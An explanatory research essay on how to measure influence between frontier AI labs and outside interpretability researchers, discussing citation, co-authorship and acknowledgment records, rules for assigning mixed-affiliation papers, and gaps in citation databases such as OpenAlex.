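# Influence between AI labs and outside interpretability researchers: what citations, co-authorship and acknowledgments show

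## The question, and the records that bear on it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, mostly by examining the computations inside it. Engineers write the code that trains a large language model, but training produces the model's billions of numerical weights, which have no labels. A researcher who wants to know how a model reached an answer has to work backwards from those weights.

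Two small experiments illustrate the work. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, asked Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A model can answer this without ever writing the word "spider". They examined Qwen's intermediate states with a tool that turns each state into a ranked list of words, and "spiders" ranked first. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lin guessed that the computation ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and suppressed the part that seemed to represent Texas. The model then answered Albany, the capital of New York. Lin considers this fairly strong evidence for the guess, though not proof.

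Much of this research is called mechanistic interpretability, which usually means trying to reverse-engineer a model's computations. Chris Olah coined the term around 2020 at OpenAI, and members of his group later moved to Anthropic, where they publish on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread. Usage has since drifted, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four senses of the term. In one of them, a paper is mechanistic because its authors belong to a certain community, whatever their method. Collecting "mechanistic" papers in that sense means selecting them partly by their authors' social ties, which is a problem for a study of influence between researchers.

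### Who does the work

The most relevant labs are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train frontier models and also study how they work internally. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's dedicated interpretability team, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists as a safety group. At OpenAI, Nick Cammarata started an effort in 2023 to have AI systems label the neurons of other AI systems.

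The organisations outside the labs are more varied. University groups do a large part of the work. Nonprofits such as EleutherAI and Decode Research train and release research tools, and Decode's website Neuronpedia lets anyone inspect a model's internals in a browser. Goodfire, a start-up that markets itself on interpretability, reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Some contributors belong to no institution. The logit lens, for example, is a widely used technique that comes from a 2020 blog post by a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist.

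Fellowship programmes link the labs with outside researchers. MATS, which Saphra and Wiegreffe call a key point of entry for newcomers from outside machine learning, pairs junior researchers with mentors, many of whom work at labs. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and the Transformer Circuits Thread includes work by both its fellows and its permanent staff.

Outside researchers cannot open the weights of Anthropic's Claude, so they work on models that companies have chosen to release. The twelve models that Lin and Chanin had ready for their tool came from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen families. Companies therefore shape outside research before labs and outside researchers exchange any ideas, and a citation to a model's documentation is a poor measure of that influence.

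### Why the direction matters

A foundation that funds interpretability research at a university may hope that labs will use the results on the models they deploy, which requires outside work to change what labs do. If labs set the agenda instead, outside researchers may be employed independently and still study only the questions that interest a few companies. They would also be exposed to changes in those companies' priorities. For example, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of understanding models completely and turned to work it could test on measurable tasks connected to safety. If outside groups follow that team's lead, its decision redirects a good deal of research that Google DeepMind neither funds nor manages.

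Outside researchers could supply techniques while labs decide which problems to use them on. A single figure for "influence" would not distinguish between these two kinds.

### What influence means

A influenced B if B's work would have been different without A's. The difference may be as small as an extra sentence in a discussion or as large as the whole project. Admiration alone doesn't meet this definition, and neither does resemblance, since two groups can reach the same idea separately.

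No paper record directly shows influence in this sense, because nobody can rerun 2023 with one paper removed and see what everyone else would have written. The nearest substitute is to ask the people who did the work. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed researchers in many academic fields who had published papers in 2015, and asked each to rate two works in their own reference lists. The scale ran from 1, where the "paper would've been very similar without this reference", to 5, where the reference had motivated the entire project. This is very nearly the counterfactual question. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references, and 54% of the ratings were 1 or 2.

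Timing accounts for part of this. The respondents had found about 58% of the references before the project began or while designing the study or collecting data. They found the rest during analysis, writing or peer review, after they had made the main choices. The later references had less influence, and the respondents knew their contents less well.

References to more highly cited works were also more likely to have had a major influence (a rating of 4 or 5). The estimated chance was 6.2% for a work with a single citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and still only 20.6% for one with 10,000. If the most cited interpretability papers come disproportionately from labs, treating every citation as equal may understate the labs' influence.

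The survey could not measure influences that were never cited. In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) studied the content of biogeography articles and found that most of the influence on them went uncited. Reference lists therefore include many works that had little influence and omit many that had a lot. It is uncertain how far either result applies to interpretability, because biogeography is a distant field and Teplitskiy and colleagues sampled journal articles, whereas interpretability researchers often publish preprints and blog posts. The two studies are better taken as reasons for caution than as a way to correct citation counts.

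### Three records

Three parts of a published paper bear on the question, and each records a different act.

A reference list shows which earlier works a paper cites, but not whether it cites them to credit a source, supply background, compare results or criticise a rival. It also omits influence that did not come through a citable document. If someone at a lab explains over a call how to make a method work, the outside team's next paper may cite the method without mentioning the call. Lin reports that Anthropic staff spent significant time helping other organisations, including his own, understand and implement their circuit-tracing tools.

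An author list records which people shared the work and accept joint credit for it, and the institution each chose to name. It is good evidence of contact, but it misses influence between people who never worked together, which must be more common. For example, a student may read a lab's paper and drop one project for another without anyone at the lab learning the student's name. An author list also doesn't show whose idea the paper was.

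Acknowledgments record thanks, usually for comments, discussion, funding or computing resources, and can reveal contact that appears nowhere else. Saphra and Wiegreffe, writing from a university and a nonprofit institute about a community in which labs are prominent, thank Nanda of Google DeepMind and Olah of Anthropic for discussion and feedback. Two leading lab researchers therefore gave input before the paper appeared, but the acknowledgment does not show what either of them changed or whether either agreed with the result. Because authors thank people they have dealt with, acknowledgments also leave out a stranger whose blog post gave them the idea.

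Work that labs keep to themselves doesn't show up in citations, co-authorship or acknowledgments. Surveys of the field have the same limit. Arb Research, for example, used only public information to produce the *Shallow review*.

### Three readings of the evidence

One reading is that labs lead and others follow. Labs have the largest models, the computing power and the audience, so other researchers take up the problems they choose. The best example is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features, ideally one per concept. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how Anthropic's promising results with the technique in 2023 prompted a flurry of follow-up work, and say that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus of the mechanistic community. But several of the follow-ups they list came from OpenAI,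 Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself, so some of this was labs following labs. They also trace interest in sparse encoding among language researchers back to 2018.

On another reading, outside groups supply ideas and labs scale them up. The logit lens is a good example because the mathematics makes the relation clear. A language model processes text in layers, then multiplies its final internal state by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies W early, computing Wh from the state h at a middle layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, the tool behind the spider example. The Jacobian lens computes WJh, where J estimates how a small change in h would carry through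 the remaining layers, averaged over a thousand prompts. (Both lenses also normalise the state before applying W.) If J is the identity matrix, the two lenses are the same. The paper calls the new tool a "principled refinement" of the old one, and the Anthropic team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose internals outsiders could not have examined.

This probably makes nostalgebraist an influence on Anthropic in the sense defined above, but the formula does not prove it. Someone who asked which words a given state makes more likely could arrive at J without having heard of the logit lens, and then notice the similarity while writing up the work.

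Outside the lab, Lin and Chanin had the Jacobian lens running on their twelve open models four days after it came out, and in October 2026 Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced an improved version, the J++ lens. A study of records from July 2026 onward would show a lab leading, but extending it back to 2020 would show that the lab had taken up an outsider's idea before outsiders used the lab's version.

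The remaining reading is that interpretability is one mixed community in which the line between labs and outsiders means little. People often cross that line. Cammarata, who was at OpenAI in 2023, now works at Goodfire, where in October 2026 he argued that most neurons in a language model have one main function. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, publicly disputed this argument, which reverses the view that Cammarata's OpenAI project had helped to spread. A later paper that builds on the argument could be counted as influenced by Goodfire or, indirectly, by OpenAI. Joint projects also blur the line. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a shared review of circuit tracing, for which four teams divided the work of building and testing eleven variants of one component. The following January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced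 more collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*.

The same event can fit more than one reading. Five organisations wrote the circuit-tracing review together, which suggests a mixed community, but they were extending a method that Anthropic had chosen and released, which suggests that a lab was leading. To tell the readings apart, we need to consider how the work would have gone otherwise and look at the pattern over many papers. If labs lead, lab papers should receive more than their expected share of outsiders' citations, meaning the share they would receive if authors cited without regard to who wrote a paper, and labs should not cite outside papers more than expected. If outsiders supply the ideas, the methods that labs build on should trace back to outside work, even if the citation totals favour labs.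 In a mixed community, citations in both directions should be close to the expected share among papers on the same topic.

### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often AI labs and outside interpretability researchers cite each other. A 2026 survey of AI safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences suggests, as possible future work, checking whether papers from established organisations cite independent ones and mapping the citation flow. *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 co-authorship study by social scientists, considered citation analysis but rejected it because the researchers found no convincing way to weight citations by time in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and because they thought citations much harder to interpret than shared bylines. They were also studying collaboration, not influence. Timing matters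 less for counting which group cites which than for ranking papers by impact, though newer papers have still had fewer chances to be cited. The ambiguity of citations is harder to get around, and the only remedy seems to be reading the papers.

The counting is feasible, since others have done it for AI research as a whole. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that academic and industry papers each tend to cite their own side, and that the tendency is stronger in industry papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers are more insular in their citations than other AI papers. Neither study isolates interpretability, where there are few labs and much of the important work appears on company websites.

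A study of interpretability would first have to decide which papers count as a lab's, since a paper by a fellow with a lab mentor could be counted either way. It would then gather the papers, including posts and web publications that citation databases omit, and compare the references in each direction with the expected share. Next it would read a sample of the citing papers to separate the methods they use from the works they only mention, and check author lists and acknowledgments for contact that the references don't show. Finally, it would allow for work that labs have done but not published before choosing among the three readings.

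## Deciding which papers come from a lab

Many interpretability papers have some authors at a lab and others outside it. Anyone counting citations has to decide where these papers belong, and the decision can turn an outside citation into a self-citation. Suppose authors from Anthropic and MIT write a paper together and cite earlier Anthropic work. This counts as an outsider citing a lab if the paper is assigned to MIT, but as the lab citing itself if the paper is assigned to Anthropic.

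Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reviewed what the field has yet to solve. Their author list makes a good test case because it includes almost every kind of organisation that does this work. The journal version gives these affiliations for its 29 authors:

| Kind of organisation | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | Anthropic: Batson, Lindsey, Wu. Google DeepMind: Conmy, Nanda | 5 |
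| Start-ups | Goodfire: McGrath. Leap Laboratories: Rumbelow | 2 |
| Other research organisations | Apollo Research: Sharkey, Chughtai, Bushnaq, Goldowsky-Dill, Heimersheim, Ortega. Decode Research: Bloom. EleutherAI: Biderman. FAR.AI: Garriga-Alonso. MATS: Miller. METR: Saunders. Pr(AI)²R: Geiger. Timaeus: Hoogland | 13 |
| Universities | MIT: Michaud, Casper, Tegmark. Northeastern: Bau, Todd. Harvard: Wattenberg. King's College London and Imperial College London: Schoots. Tel Aviv: Geva. Melbourne: Murfet | 9 |

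### Five rules and one paper

The simplest rule assigns a paper to its first author's employer. Sharkey was at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, so the review counts as an outside paper. In machine learning the first author usually does most of the writing, and the rule is a fair guide to who did the hands-on work. But it favours universities and fellowship programmes, because a senior lab researcher who supervises a junior first author from outside the lab is usually listed late, and the lab gets no credit.

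Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a looser rule. They accepted a paper if its first author listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI as an affiliation, or if one of those companies published it on its website. They found 80 safety papers from January 2022 to July 2024, 19 of them on mechanistic interpretability. In the paper's online discussion, a Google DeepMind researcher estimated that the dataset missed about half of the interpretability team's output. Most of the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link from the company's website. The dataset included Anthropic's informal "Circuits Updates", because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts that the researcher considered comparable. The comparison between the two labs therefore depended partly on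 what each lab chose to call a paper.

An any-affiliation count credits an institution with every paper that has at least one of its authors. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page ranks organisations this way. Under this rule, the review counts as a paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and each of the other 17 institutions, two of which, FAR.AI and EleutherAI, list it on their own websites. The rule measures participation, so it favours organisations whose staff play small parts in many projects, as lab staff often do. It also gives extra weight to papers shared by many institutions, and counts this one 19 times. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) argues that citation comparisons between fields can't be properly adjusted when every institution gets full credit, and recommends dividing the credit.

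Nature Index's *Frequently asked questions* describes a measure of fractional authorship called Share, which splits one point per article among the authors' institutions. By this measure, Apollo gets 0.21 of the review, Anthropic 0.10 and Google DeepMind 0.07, so the two AI labs together get 5/29, or 0.17. (Splitting the point equally among the 19 institutions would give the labs 0.11.) Share treats all authors as equal contributors, but equal contributions seem unlikely in a review with 29 authors. It also favours institutions that put many names on a paper and gives the sole supervisor of a large team very little credit.

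A coder can also try to name the single organisation that led the work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* was announced by its authors on the forum LessWrong as a synthesis "by Apollo Research on behalf of Schmidt Sciences", a philanthropic funder, so Apollo is the primary organisation. Few papers come with such a clear statement, so the coder usually has to guess. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the 2026 survey of conference papers, a language model made these judgements for papers with a connection to a known safety organisation. It credited companies only if their own authors led the paper, but it credited fellowship programmes even if they appeared only in the acknowledgments. According to the survey's footnotes, the model was also deliberately lenient with non-corporate organisations such as Mila, a research institute in Montreal, which was credited with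 some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. The survey's ranking by primary organisation therefore understates labs relative to other organisations.

The remaining option is a separate class for mixed papers, which would clearly include the review. This avoids guessing who led, but a big team is likely to be mixed by chance. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, calculated how likely this is. If a fifth of all authors work in industry, the rest are academics and teams form at random, the chance that a team of k people includes both is 1 − 0.8^k − 0.2^k. That is 32% for two authors, 67% for five and 99.8% for 29. Their full formula also allows for authors of unknown type. They divided the observed share of mixed papers by the share expected from team sizes, and the result was well below one in every large subfield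 of AI they examined. Academics and industry researchers therefore write together less often than they would by chance, even though mixed papers are common.

A study of influence would probably do best to code authors instead of papers. If coders record each author's affiliations, position in the list and footnotes, they can apply the first-author, any-affiliation, fractional and mixed-class rules, and they have most of what they need to judge the primary organisation. The main analysis can then keep lab, outside and mixed papers separate.

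### Hard cases

Fellows are hard to classify under these rules. A MATS fellow who writes a paper with a Google DeepMind mentor isn't employed by the lab, but the mentor may have suggested the question. Counting the paper as outside work could overstate outside influence if Google DeepMind later cites it, because the idea may have come partly from the lab. Counting it as the lab's would hide any ideas that came from the fellow. I would keep the fellow as an outside author, class the paper as mixed if the mentor is a co-author, and flag it if the mentor appears only in the acknowledgments. I would add a second flag to papers from a lab's own fellowship, because the lab runs the programme and also supplies the mentor. I would then count citations with and without the flagged papers.

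Job changes make even a single paper hard to assign. The journal version of the review by Sharkey and colleagues has the footnote "Work done prior to joining Anthropic", although the byline lists Anthropic as the affiliation for that work. If the footnote covers one author, counting that person under their earlier employer lowers the labs' share from 5/29 to 4/29, unless that employer was also a lab. The footnote doesn't name the employer. Contact addresses are weaker evidence of affiliation. Sharkey gave an Apollo address in the January 2025 preprint and a personal one in the journal version that September, though the byline still listed Apollo. He may have left, or he may have wanted an address that would last.

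*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) rightly uses the affiliation each author held at the time of the paper. Where a footnote shows that the author did the work somewhere else, the footnote should override the byline. Old papers should never be assigned to a researcher's present employer, which would credit Nick Cammarata's work at OpenAI to Goodfire. Researchers' moves are also worth tracking, and *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) does this by building each author's job history from the affiliations on successive papers. When someone joins a lab and cites their own earlier university work, the citation is counted as a lab citing an outsider. Labs do acquire ideas by hiring, so the study should include these citations but count them separately. Job histories built from papers will miss the moves of anyone who stops publishing afterward.

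Students who intern at a lab may list the university, the lab or both. The lab employs them and usually has to approve the project, so they should count as lab authors on papers from the internship and as university authors afterwards. This only works if the paper mentions the internship. Otherwise the lab's work will be counted as outside work, and the first-author rule will make the error worse when the intern is first author.

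Start-ups such as Goodfire need their own category because they are companies but not labs, since they don't train frontier models. A study that sorts authors into only academia and industry groups them with Google DeepMind, which raises the corporate share of the review's authors from 17% to 24%. A start-up that sells to labs also has a commercial reason to work on what its customers care about, so it makes sense to check whether the results for outside researchers hold when these firms are excluded.

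Schoots lists two London universities, so each gets half of her 1/29 and the labs' share doesn't change. If one of the two were a lab, the lab should get that half, and under the class rule the paper should count as mixed. Authors with both a university and a company affiliation seem to be uncommon in research generally. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a study that put them at between under 3% and 4.6%, depending on the discipline. But such figures leave out professors with part-time lab jobs who list only their university, and a coder would have to check personal websites to find them.

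### Reading affiliations from PDFs

Citation databases often lack authors' affiliations, particularly for conference papers. For *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yamauchi and Katsurai therefore took them from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023.

Yamauchi and Katsurai used GROBID, a program that extracts titles, authors and affiliations from PDFs, and got 25,581 distinct affiliation strings. One university can appear under many strings, so they used a second program, S2AFF, to match the strings to the Research Organization Registry, a public list of institutions. S2AFF matched 22,408 strings to 2,648 institutions with a score above 0.9. The registry assigns each institution one of eight types. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted only "Company" as industry and grouped nonprofits and government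 bodies with academia.

For the 3,173 strings without a match, they compared three methods: a labelled list backed up by keywords, a web search that checked whether the top results had academic or government addresses, and a trained text classifier. They accepted a label when all three agreed. Four people settled the other 1,842 by hand, which took about 35 hours. The human check would matter a lot for interpretability, because the keyword method treats any unlisted name without a word like "School" or "Department" as industry. It would label METR and Timaeus as industry unless they were on the list.

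Yamauchi and Katsurai report no error rate for the whole procedure. S2AFF has a recall of 0.983, but this was measured on a carefully prepared dataset, and the strings that GROBID produces are messier. The text classifier scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yamauchi and Katsurai acknowledge that GROBID's omissions may have affected the results.

They found 1,919 mixed papers, 9.3% of the total. The number rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 and then fell. Since 2012, about 80% of the mixed papers had an academic first author, so they conclude that academia leads these collaborations. That conclusion is too strong, because first authorship suggests who wrote the papers but not who chose the question or paid for the computing. They also trained a model to distinguish the abstracts of mixed papers from those of papers with no company involved. On equal numbers of each, it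 was right 61% of the time, against 49% for guessing, so the two kinds of paper have fairly similar content. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba had by far the most mixed papers, so it is doubtful how much of this applies to Anthropic or OpenAI.

A language model can do the same job more cheaply. Maganur and Kejriwal used GPT-4o-mini to classify AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 by their affiliations, for a total of $19.62. Its labels were right for 87% of 100 papers checked by hand, and for 93% when it could also use email addresses. But 16,462 of the 44,832 papers from 2025 remained unclassified. The email step also treats addresses ending in .ai as industry, which would be wrong for EleutherAI and FAR.AI, both nonprofits.

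### When the rule decides the result

The quickest way to check how much the mixed papers matter is to count them all as industry papers, then count none of them. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, 18,353 papers have no company author and 277 have only company authors. Industry's share is 1.3% if only those 277 papers count, roughly 3% if papers are assigned by first author, and 10.7% if one company author is enough. Industry produces "about a tenth" of this research only under the last rule.

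Some findings hold whether or not mixed papers are counted as industry work. Among the 2025 preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal could classify, purely academic papers are 65% of the total either way, but industry's share is 9% without the mixed papers and 35% with them. The unclassified papers need the same check. In a hand-checked sample of 50 from 2025, 30% were mixed, a higher proportion than among the classified papers.

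Comparisons of citation impact are especially sensitive to how joint papers, those with both company and university authors, are classified. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that joint AI papers are cited more than company-only papers, and company-only papers more than university-only ones, so assigning the joint papers to either side raises that side's average. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of language-processing research, reports citations for papers with at least one university author and for papers with at least one industry author. Joint papers count toward both figures, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it would if joint papers were set aside.

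As author teams grow, more papers will include someone from a lab even if labs do no more of the work, so an any-affiliation count will rise while a fractional count stays flat. Readers need both counts to tell whether a lab is doing more research or author lists are just getting longer. Totals can differ greatly by counting method. The 2026 survey credits Google DeepMind with 42 safety papers as primary organisation and 107 by any affiliation.

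## Finding the papers that citation databases miss

Checking reference lists by hand is slow, so most studies of citations start from a database that stores a record for each paper and a link for each reference. To compare labs with outside researchers, a study needs the database to have a record of each paper, the right institutions, and a complete set of references. For interpretability papers, at least one of these is often missing.

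### How a database links papers

OpenAlex is a free database that a nonprofit launched in 2022. It holds over 320 million works, and its methods are public. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, it collects records from the agencies that issue DOIs (permanent identifiers for documents), from repositories such as arXiv, and from more than 50 million open-access PDFs.

A paper may exist as a preprint, a journal article and a copy on a university's server. According to OpenAlex's *Works Overview*, the database merges copies that share an identifier, such as a DOI. Otherwise it compares titles and authors' names, which is less certain.

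According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, the database takes a paper's reference list from the record supplied by the publisher or repository and, for open-access work, from the PDF itself. It then tries to match each reference to a work it already holds, using the DOI if there is one and other details if not. If nothing matches, it drops the reference.

Web of Science and Scopus, the main commercial databases, keep a secondary entry for a cited document that they don't index (Borrego and Urbano 2025, *OpenAlex*). A blog post cited in a journal article therefore has an entry in Scopus but not in OpenAlex. Scopus is still of limited use here, because many of the papers that cite interpretability blog posts are themselves preprints or web pages.

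Google Scholar indexes the full text of academic documents across the web, so it covers much more, with less control over quality. It offers no bulk download, which makes it a poor tool for mapping who cites whom. Semantic Scholar, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, offers its data in bulk. It extracts references from PDFs, so it has trouble picking up web essays that have no PDF.

OpenAlex works fairly well for ordinary journal articles. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) found it on par with the commercial databases for recent work when the comparison was limited to a core of publications similar to the one those databases cover. Coverage is worse outside that core. Borrego and Urbano found that 64% of OpenAlex's records had no references, although some of those are library guides and front matter, which would have few anyway.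 In one example they give, OpenAlex kept five of an article's nine references, and three of the four missing ones were government documents.

OpenAlex counts can also include citations that no author made. In *Help*, a post to an OpenAlex discussion group, a user listed papers with more references in the database than in print, including one with 43 instead of 38, and reported thousands of similar cases.

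### Why interpretability is badly served

Much interpretability research appears outside the sources that OpenAlex harvests. Anthropic's team publishes on the Transformer Circuits Thread, and the logit lens came from a blog post. Other results appear on the forum LessWrong, Neuronpedia's blog or conference workshop pages. Some of these works also have a preprint, but many have neither a DOI nor a PDF.

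When a citation database has no record of a web-only work, it misses every reference to that work and every reference the work makes. Suppose an outside paper has 40 references, 10 to a lab's work and 30 to other people's. Six of the lab's works and three of the others exist only on the web and have no record in OpenAlex. The lab's true share of the references is 25% (10 of 40), but its share in the database is 13% (4 of 31). In this invented example, the missing records cut the lab's apparent influence by about half.

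Missing citations can also favour a lab. When a Google DeepMind preprint cites a forum post by an unaffiliated researcher and OpenAlex drops the reference, the database misses an outsider's influence on the lab. It is not known whether databases miss more of the labs' influence on outsiders or more of the outsiders' influence on labs. The answer probably differs between Anthropic, which publishes so much on its own site, and labs that rely more on preprints.

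A paper with a database record may still have no institution listed. OpenAlex identifies institutions through the Research Organization Registry (ROR), the public list that Yamauchi and Katsurai also used. Justin Barrett, an engineer who built OpenAlex's matching model, told ROR (2023) that OpenAlex had decided to leave out any institution without a ROR record. This works well for universities, but small, young organisations, which do much of the outside work in interpretability, seem more likely to lack a ROR record.

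*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), citing the OECD's AI data site, reports that about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex have any affiliation data. Some of that data is also wrong. Borrego and Urbano cite a check of one French engineering school in which OpenAlex found 93% of the school's papers, but 24% of the papers it returned belonged to other institutions.

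A missing affiliation can be worse than a missing paper. If OpenAlex recognises only the university on a paper written jointly with an AI lab, outside researchers who cite it appear to be citing other outsiders.

### A study that had to add Anthropic by hand

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, ran into these problems while comparing companies with universities. They collected 9,439 generative-AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They classed 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability.

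Most of the papers came from searching OpenAlex titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAI's and Anthropic's research also came from the companies' websites, partly through lists that Delaney and colleagues had made. The citation counts came from searching Google Scholar for each paper's title.

They used fractional authorship, dividing citations as well as papers. Their main totals were:

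| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies had fewer than half as many papers as the universities but about 1.5 times as many citations. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most cited universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

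(The paper's tables contain a puzzle. The rows for "all" generative-AI papers add up to 8,261, and the total reaches 9,439 only if the 1,178 safety papers are added on top. Either the "all" rows leave out the safety papers, which seems likelier given the percentages elsewhere in the paper, or the headline total counts those papers twice.)

Strauss and colleagues state in a footnote that OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic. If they had relied on OpenAlex alone, the companies' citations would have fallen by 6.8%, to 119,845 − 8,127 = 111,718, and the average per paper would have fallen from 78 to 76. The omission would not have been noticeable from the corporate total, and the conclusion that companies out-cite universities would still have held. But a study of interpretability using the same data would have missed one of the field's main publishers.

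Another footnote reports a gap they couldn't fill. Their data lacks OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. They had only an earlier version under a different title, with no citations attached. The missing paper has more citations than everything they recorded for Anthropic, and adding it would raise OpenAI's total by 73% and the companies' total by 11%. In a field where a few works get most of the citations, the number of missing papers is a poor measure of how far off a citation count is.

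The website search also introduced a bias, because Strauss and colleagues counted all the research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites as generative AI, including research blog posts, whereas a paper from Google DeepMind or a university had to contain one of the search terms. They note that they probably understated the companies' impact by not collecting papers from Meta's site, but they didn't collect university groups' blog posts either. Applied to interpretability, this procedure would recover the labs' web publications but still miss those of outside researchers.

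Their totals also don't show who cited a paper. A Google Scholar count of 500 could come mostly from other labs, universities or people outside AI research, so the table above is evidence of attention but not of labs influencing outside researchers.

### Whether OpenAlex has improved

The statement about Anthropic dates from 2025 and may describe missing affiliation labels more than missing papers. Strauss and colleagues also say that OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, and Anthropic has posted many papers on arXiv. Most likely, OpenAlex held many of these papers but didn't link them to Anthropic.

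OpenAlex's *Institutions*, a documentation page from 2026, describes a matching process in several stages. A trained model reads each affiliation, a monthly pass corrects the model's common errors, and ROR's own matching tool fills in gaps. On a benchmark, the process finds about 92% of the institutions it should, and about 93% of its matches are right. The model was last trained in April 2023, and OpenAlex warns that it can miss organisations that joined the registry after that date, which only the later stages can catch. The page does not mention Anthropic. OpenAlex also still drops references to works it doesn't hold, which affects web-only work.

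The claim that OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers may be out of date, but the problem may not be fully fixed either. A researcher could test this in an afternoon by looking up the titles of about 30 Anthropic papers, half from arXiv and half from the company's own sites, and noting whether each has a record, whether the record names Anthropic and how many references it lists. The same test on 30 papers from small outside groups would show whether the database's records are equally complete for both sides.

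### Four ways to build a corpus

Conference proceedings give the cleanest corpus, because the list of papers is complete and anyone can check it. Yamauchi and Katsurai used them. To compare AI ethics with AI safety, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. They couldn't do the same for AI safety, which has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Interpretability papers are also spread across general machine-learning conferences, and proceedings exclude the field's web publications.

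A keyword search of a database covers many venues at once. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, searched only OpenAlex so that its five fields would be comparable. The search returned 76,940 records, the most the interface would supply, so there may have been more. The audit also excluded work that was neither peer-reviewed nor posted on arXiv or two similar servers. That rule is sensible for studying academic papers in medicine or law, but in interpretability it would exclude the logit lens post and any Anthropic paper that exists only on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

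Lab websites fill part of this gap, and the 2024 survey by Delaney and colleagues is the early model for using them. They went through three companies' sites by hand and searched arXiv with a program. An error in the program's first version excluded some relevant papers, and they issued a corrected report in September 2024. Their data ends in July 2024, so it is now useful mainly as history and as a list to test newer searches against.

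The remaining approach is to list organisations and people in advance and collect whatever they have published. For AI safety, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 labs and individual researchers, including preprints from their websites, because so much recent work appears as preprints and blog posts. This gave them 1,780 papers, up to July 2025. They took the 35 names from earlier surveys of the field, so the list probably leaves out people those surveys overlooked, some of whom may be the little-known outsiders whose influence a study like this is meant to detect. The 2026 survey of papers at the main machine-learning conferences also used a list of organisations, but only to assign credit for papers it had already collected.

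For interpretability, a list of organisations is probably the best starting point, provided that it covers outside groups as thoroughly as labs. Reading the references in the collected papers would then add interpretability works missing from the collection, and should turn up posts like nostalgebraist's. This method finds only work that somebody cited, though, so it can't show how much outside work the labs ignored.

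### A coverage checklist

1. **Merge duplicate versions.** Treat the preprint, the published paper, the web page and the forum announcement as one work, and pool the papers that cite any of them, counting each citing paper once. Keep the earliest date and all the listed affiliations. Search for old titles too, since a change of title may be what cost Strauss and colleagues OpenAI's 13,000 citations.

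2. **Add web-only papers by the same rule for both sides.** One workable rule is to include any post that reports a new method or experiment, whatever its publisher calls it. If the study searches Anthropic's site, it should also search Neuronpedia, EleutherAI's blog, LessWrong and the workshop pages. The references need collecting as well, either from the page itself or from a bibliography file like the one on Anthropic's site.

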